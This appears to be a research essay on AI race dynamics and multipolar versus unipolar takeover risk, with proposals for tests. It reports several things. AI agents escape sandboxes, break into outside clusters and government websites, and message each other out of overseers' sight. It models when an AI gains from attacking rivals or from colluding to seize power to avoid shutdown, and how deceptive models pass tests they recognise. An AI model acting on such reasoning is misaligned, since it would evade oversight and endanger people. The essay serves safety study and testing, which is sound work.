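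The six successes aren't independent, though. According to the same report, all six attacks also relied on one previously unpublished flaw, which the model found afresh each time. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on it, roughly a hundred times the cost of one Firefox attack. A better model might succeed, so the failure is stronger evidence of GLM-5.3's limits than of Chrome's safety.

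Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3 changed who can get this skill, because Zhipu can't cut off someone who runs the model on their own machines.

Few people can do that, because a model of this size needs a server. Most modified models are far smaller. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is 8.1 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Renting an uncensored model wasn't easy either in October 2025, when OpenRouter, a large service for renting access to models, had only one among its 529 models. The few modified models that could do serious damage are therefore expensive to run. The thousands that anyone can run at home are mostly weak, though that changes as smaller models improve.

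Even the largest open models trail the best closed ones. In a six-hour test of attack development, the open GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and the closed Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Defenders with access to a stronger closed model can look for flaws before attackers with an open one find them.

Defenders use open models too. By its own count, Zhipu has identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two outside evaluations found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities.

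Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches users, and Epoch's experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers before then. A software company can reduce this risk by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Once users have the fix, it protects them against that flaw whichever model an attacker uses.

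## Do rival developers restrain each other or hurry each other?

A developer that slows down may lose customers and fall behind its rivals, so rivalry can make everyone less careful, which is the competition assumption. Rivals could also make each other safer by joining in a slowdown or, as the balance assumption requires, by catching each other's dangerous systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026. OpenAI did so mostly after its own accidents, and there is no public record of a rival stopping any of those accidents.

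### Pressure to keep up

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. By September the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a month apart, so Anthropic would rarely have such a lead. This directly supports the competition assumption, because the closeness of the race had become a reason not to pause.

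A rival's release can also make a company work faster. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 took first place in November 2025, and regained the lead within 23 days. We don't know whether OpenAI cut any safety work to do so.

DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3.2 soon afterwards, with a system card that mentions no safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some without publishing the results. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but feared that American companies would use such releases as an excuse to cut corners themselves. V3.2 alone doesn't confirm that prediction. Dario Amodei gave a related reason for not stopping altogether. In his essay of 30 November 2026, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of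 its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, again after security incidents. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays TechCrunch's account of one incident, in which an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, and users' images leaked as a result. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites.

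OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model had done worse in safety tests.

Public pressure probably contributed. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Former researchers' warnings had spread widely, and employees had resigned. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped new signups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. Pausing training can free chips for paying customers, so a pause may have hurt OpenAI less than usual. But the company says its September pause did hurt its competitive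 position, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

Anthropic gives a different reason for delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei admits that continuing smaller-scale research will make up for part of the lost time.

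The six-week pause may have set Anthropic back less than its length suggests. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement, and one commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. This is plausible, since Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. Another commenter suggests that Anthropic could wait because Chinese companies were finding distillation harder and OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic slowed down partly because its rivals had already slowed, which would fit its February policy.

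Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI, although one day's price can move for many reasons.

Politics may have affected the timing too. Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* expected new efforts to regulate AI to follow. Amodei used the same essay to propose what a law should contain. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objected that incumbents would get to write any rules aimed at companies with armies of lawyers, and that those rules would shut out everyone else. A speed limit does tend to favor whoever is ahead by preserving the existing ranking, which is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set it.

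### What does a 14-day wait cost?

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on future models' capabilities. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

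If a new model multiplies the pace of research by u, waiting costs

days of progress lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/u)

By the earlier estimate for Anthropic's best internal model, u is about 1.09 when AI speeds up 55 percent of the work. A 14-day wait then delays each model by little more than a day, and a 90-day wait delays it by about a week. If AI did 90 percent of the work, u would be 1.43, and the delays would rise to about 4 days and 27 days. A developer therefore gives up very little under the current rule, but would give up more as AI-run research became more powerful. The rule also sets a minimum time between generations of AI, which on Ord's argument prevents growth from becoming infinite by any fixed date.

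### Did rivals join in?

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). *Import AI 467*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reproduces the text. The signatories say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. They did not promise to slow down, so the statement is better evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure than that they can resist it.

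On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* says the accord relies on self-regulation, and that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Axios had reported a few days earlier that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The two countries could use it to negotiate limits, but they haven't agreed on any.

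Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none will exceed until they can monitor their models better. He would measure it partly by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave each token)

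A lower score means better prediction. A score of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, while 0.69 is equivalent to choosing between two. On code from OpenAI's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

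This measure is hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they score 0.90 and 0.69 per token, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would solve this, but companies would still have to agree on which text to test. Perplexity also misses what a model gains by reasoning for longer.

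Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. By the next day no other laboratory had publicly replied, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). OpenAI's leaders repeated the general idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind but didn't say who would enforce them, whereas Amodei wants a law.

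While OpenAI held back its newest model, Google and Anthropic kept releasing theirs. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker noted, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place on a major index. This doesn't show that either company sped up to exploit OpenAI's troubles, since they must have started work on these models earlier. The companies' agreement in late 2026 was mostly about what they should all do later.

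### When does a close race reward slowing down?

Suppose two equally advanced developers share a market worth 100. If one races while the other slows down, the racer takes 20 from the other's half. Racing also makes accidents more likely, and these hurt both developers, for example through lawsuits or public backlash. Let the expected damage to each be 30 if one developer races and 40 if both do. The second racer adds only 10 because the first has already created most of the danger.

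In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A races | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B slows down, A does better by slowing down too, with 50 instead of 40. If B races, A does better by racing, with 10 instead of 0. Either outcome can therefore last, even though both companies prefer the first. A should slow down if the chance that B does so is greater than

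(g − y) / (x − y)

Here g is what a lone racer takes from its rival, x is the damage one racer does to each company, and y is the extra damage from a second racer. With the numbers above, the threshold is 50 percent, and it rises to 75 percent if g rises to 25. If g is above 30, both companies race whatever they expect of each other, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If g is below 10, both slow down.

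A close race tends to raise g. A six-week delay turns a lead of 0.7 months into a deficit of about the same size, but a company six months ahead would still lead by more than four and a half months. The deficit may be temporary, since companies have often overtaken each other. But if AI-run research greatly multiplied small leads, a company that fell behind at the wrong moment could stay behind permanently, and g would be much larger. Accidents can work in the opposite direction by raising x, as the incidents of 2026 probably did for OpenAI.

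Trust matters most when g is between the two extremes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a more elaborate game-theory paper with a similar result. In its model, companies with little trust in each other always race to disaster, those with moderate trust may stop at once or race to disaster, and those with high trust are unlikely to race forever. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside every developer could help, because rivals would no longer have to take each other's word about a pause.

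More competitors make trust harder. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 80 percent chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 41 percent.

China complicates any American agreement to slow down. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, a six-month lead would disappear in a year. But Chinese developers that depend on distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, would slow down too, since they would have less to copy. How long American companies could slow down without losing their lead therefore depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which nobody has measured well.

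### Who noticed the failures?

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself within days. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had missed its agents' messages to each other for about two months and discovered them only after the attack.

Other failures took longer to come out. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins by reviewing past test runs. The public learned of Gemini's break-ins about four months late, after the Wall Street Journal's inquiry, though Google may have known sooner. The research lab Transluce could only tentatively link the attempts on the Canadian government website to OpenAI.

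A victim, journalists and an outside lab all helped to expose failures, but there is no public case of a rival developer detecting one. Rivals may have helped indirectly, if one company's embarrassment prompted the others to check their own records. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and Meta disclosed Muse's six days after that, though the dates alone can't prove that one disclosure led to the next.

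Other AI systems did even less to stop the attack. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face to analyse the break-in, but only after it had happened. For the balance assumption to hold, defenders have to act before the harm is done:

time to notice + time to respond < time the attacker needs

OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours, and Hugging Face needed about two days to remove them all. If the agents had tried to destroy its data, that would have been too slow to stop them.

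## Which assumptions can present evidence not test?

Hugging Face was too slow to stop OpenAI's agents from copying its data, but we couldn't infer from that, or even from ten more break-ins by similar agents, whether a government could stop a system far more capable than any that existed in 2026. Some assumptions stay untested because no AI has the relevant capability yet, or because nobody has put AIs in the relevant situation. In other cases a developer or an AI may be hiding the answer, or we would see the same thing whichever model of risk were true.

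### Could any lead be decisive?

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner may also have to be safe from future attacks. The blogger pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more testable definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to. People who want to win an AI race tend to claim a milder advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", which could fall well short of domination.

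The usual historical test case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells a chapter of Bostrom's book, John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, advocated a preventive nuclear war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell sometimes did too. A 1946 plan would have put nuclear weapons under an international agency, but Stalin saw that the West could outvote him. The monopoly ended without a world government, which might suggest that a leader won't turn even a very large lead into domination.

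Bostrom argues that an AI might behave differently from states, for three reasons. States rarely gamble what they have for a chance of more, but an AI might. Members of human alliances also fear factions within them. If 60 percent of a population unite to disempower the other 40 percent, some of the 60 percent may wonder whether they will be next. Finally, a first strike would have killed an enormous number of people, while an AI might be able to disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

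The first reason depends on what the AI wants. If an AI holds a share s of the world's resources, values that share at u(s), and would lose everything in a failed attack, it should attack when

chance of success > u(s) / u(1)

An AI that holds half the world's resources and values them in proportion to their amount should attack if its chance of winning the rest is above 50 percent. If it values them by the square root of their amount, the chance must be above about 71 percent. The argument about factions depends on the unity assumption. So the American nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to what an AI would do with a decisive lead. It also isn't clear that the American lead was decisive, since the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany.

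The main reply to Bostrom is that others could mobilise matching power in time. Critics summarised by pimpale say that developing a new weapon takes physical experiments and electricity as well as intelligence, that armies need time to adopt it, and that secrets leak in the meantime. Christiano thought an AI might do well against today's unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked close. Rival states could also sabotage the leading project before it was ready.

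This reply assumes that rivals notice the danger early and can respond faster than the lead grows. Their response may also make the world more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers. States act on what they believe about the advantage, so such a war could start even if the advantage were impossible.

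We can test part of the question without superintelligence. A decisive advantage has to overcome nuclear retaliation, for example by destroying the weapons or shooting down the missiles. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one before it fires. The attacker then has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten, or about 90 percent if the chance for each is 99 percent. But a single breakthrough in detection might expose them all at once. Navies could measure how exposed their own submarines are by hunting them with the best AI-assisted sensors they have. pimpale expects the first route to domination to use a technology people can already foresee, which makes such exercises worthwhile, but they can't rule out a route nobody has thought of.

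### Does defence hold against much better attackers?

Results with today's models may not even show which side will have the advantage later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers do better in cyber conflict when both sides invest little, but that defenders may do better when both invest a lot. As an illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed:

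chance of a successful attack = 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^100

The attacker succeeds 63 percent of the time when x is 1 percent and almost always when x is 50 percent. The success rate falls back to 63 percent when x is 99 percent, and to about 10 percent when x is 99.9 percent. If we tested only models in the middle of this range, we would wrongly conclude that stronger AI leaves defenders helpless. If both sides' models overlook the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula gives. But defence against a new pathogen or a drone swarm may not follow this curve at all.

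Researchers could find out where we are on the curve by giving attackers and defenders equally capable models and repeating the contest with each generation, starting with models released since 2024. They could then repeat the contests with the attacker's model three, six or twelve months newer than the defender's, which would show how much a lead helps and whether that benefit grows.

### Would rival AIs bargain, collude or fight?

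No developer has an AI that has lasting aims of its own and is strong enough to threaten another developer's AI. How two such AIs would treat each other is therefore still a theoretical question.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the value an AI puts on winning a war (V), on attacking and failing (F) and on not attacking (N). It should attack when

chance of winning > (N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an AI (V), not attacking is worth 40 (N) and a failed attack is worth 30 (F). The AI then needs about a 14 percent chance of success to justify attacking. If a failed attack would be worth 0, because the others would retaliate or stop trading, it needs a 40 percent chance. Having more rivals also discourages an attack. An AI with an independent 90 percent chance of beating each of four rivals has only a 66 percent chance of beating them all. Uncertainty about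 who is ahead pushes each AI further towards defence.

Even AIs that would both gain from peace might fight if they can't make binding promises. Suppose A and B are dividing resources worth 100, and each would use up 10 in a war. If each is equally likely to win, fighting is worth 40 to each, so both prefer a 50–50 split. But if B will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year, it could then insist on at least 80. A would get at most 20 by waiting, so it should fight now unless B can commit to the equal split.

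Mutual inspection could make such a commitment credible. Critch's research shows how this might work for programs that can read each other's code, but verifying a commitment from the weights of a large neural network is much harder. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) cites proofs that some of the planning problems involved are intractable in the worst case. Those proofs don't rule out useful checks on particular systems, and AIs may become better at inspecting each other than we are at inspecting them. If they do, inspection would help them keep the peace, but it would also help them trust each other if they plotted against us.

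They might have a shared reason for such a plot, because people can switch off both of them. In Saklakov's model, an AI earns a reward r in each period, weights each later period by a further factor γ, and faces a chance p per period of permanent shutdown. Taking over costs C once and removes that risk. The gain from taking over is

γr / (1 − γ) − C − r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an AI gains from a takeover if it requires giving up less than about 49 periods' reward. This assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI places no value on people's safety. If a takeover required giving up 80 periods' reward, neither of two such AIs would gain by acting alone, but both might gain if each gave up 40. The argument against collusion is that afterwards they would be rivals with no humans to restrain either of them, so each might do better by warning us about the other.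 Saklakov leaves open whether rival AIs would collude or compete, and only conjectures that one AI with a reason to seize power could destabilise the whole group.

Today's models collude in some experiments, for example by keeping prices high, but their profits are imaginary and they can't carry out a serious threat. Researchers also set many of the conditions that matter, such as how patient an agent is. In Saklakov's formula, if the discount factor γ falls to 0.9, a takeover isn't worthwhile for the agent even when the cost term is zero. We may therefore learn little about a later model with long-term aims from one that colludes because of cues in its prompt or training data.

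Trials with agents from several developers would still be useful, especially if researchers repeated them with every generation of models, because the trend would matter more than any single result. Researchers could compare groups of copies of one model with mixed groups on a task where all the agents can gain by deceiving a human supervisor, and give every agent an easy way to report the others. The agents in half the groups would know who had developed each member. Agents in some groups could also read each other's instructions and reasoning, to test whether inspection leads to honest cooperation or to better-organised cheating. About 200 groups per condition would give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between reporting rates of 10 and 20 percent.

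### What developers and models can hide

We can't tell from public scores whether a developer has a large private lead. To find out, an outside evaluator could give every leading developer's best internal model the same secret test on the same day each quarter, then publish the gaps between the models, measured in months. The evaluator should also publish what share of each developer's research is led by AI, because a gap that grows with this share would be evidence for the compounding assumption. The evaluators whom Anthropic plans to admit could supervise its part of the test.

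The test would have to be more precise than existing indexes. Epoch's index cannot reliably detect a three-month change in a lead.

A voluntary scheme is also weakest for secret capabilities, where we need it most. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while secret, such as a drone swarm hidden by an AI laboratory. A developer with a secret capability could refuse the test or submit a weaker model, so evaluators would have to check its claims against records of how it used its computing power.

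A model can also hide its aims by behaving well whenever it thinks someone is watching. Suppose a deceptive model recognises 90 percent of tests and misbehaves in the rest. If the tests are independent, it has a 12 percent chance of passing all 20 in a set, so 20 clean results are about eight times as likely from an honest model. But if the deceptive model recognises every test, or is waiting until a takeover could succeed, even a thousand clean results are just as likely from it as from an honest one.

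Researchers can measure how well they detect hidden aims by planting some. One team would train a secret aim into some versions of a model but not others, and auditors who don't know which is which would examine the weights, training data and behaviour. If the auditors caught 90 percent of the planted aims with no false alarms, a model without such an aim would be 10 times as likely to pass the audit as a model with one. If they caught only half, it would be twice as likely. Aims that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so these ratios are probably too high for ordinary models.

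### We only see the years before a takeover

All counts of developers come from before any takeover. Both the unified and distributed models allow for many developers at that stage, so we can't use the count alone to choose between them.

The absence of a takeover is only slightly more informative. If a version of the unipolar model gave a takeover a 2 percent chance by the end of 2026, reaching that date without one counts against that version by a factor of 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02. Even this small update is open to dispute, because nobody would be left to record a takeover that killed everyone. Famous historical takeovers have the opposite bias, because we remember the ones that succeeded. The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, for example, make small forces with better technology look unstoppable.

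To avoid this selection effect, we need quantities that should differ between the two models before a takeover, such as the gap between developers as AI does more of the research. Advocates of each model could publish the gaps they expect when AI leads 50, 75 and 90 percent of research at the leading developer. This would make it harder to claim afterwards that whatever happened fitted the theory. It wouldn't help much with a version in which the breakaway starts only after AI does 99 percent of the work and ends within weeks.

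| Untested question | Test | Would favour the unipolar model | Would favour the multipolar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a lead be decisive? | Exercises against retaliatory forces | One side can find and disable nearly all of them | Enough survive to retaliate |
| Does defence hold? | Contests between model generations | A fixed lead in months wins more often with each generation | Defenders keep up, even with older models |
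| Do rival AIs restrain each other? | Mixed-developer trials | Mixed groups collude as readily as copies, so rivals offer no protection | Agents refuse to collude and report each other |
| Are there private leads? | Quarterly tests of internal models | One developer pulls away as AI leads more of its research | Private gaps stay as small as public ones |
| Do copies share a hidden aim? | Blind audits, checked with planted aims | Auditors find a long-term aim shared by all copies | Auditors who catch planted aims find no others |
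| Is the breakaway still to come? | Forecasts published in advance | Gaps widen at the predicted share of AI-led research | Gaps stay small after AI leads nearly all research |

Researchers could use models already on sale to begin the mixed-developer trials and the contests between generations. The submarine exercises would probably stay secret, because a navy that learned how to find every submarine would have good reason not to publish the result.
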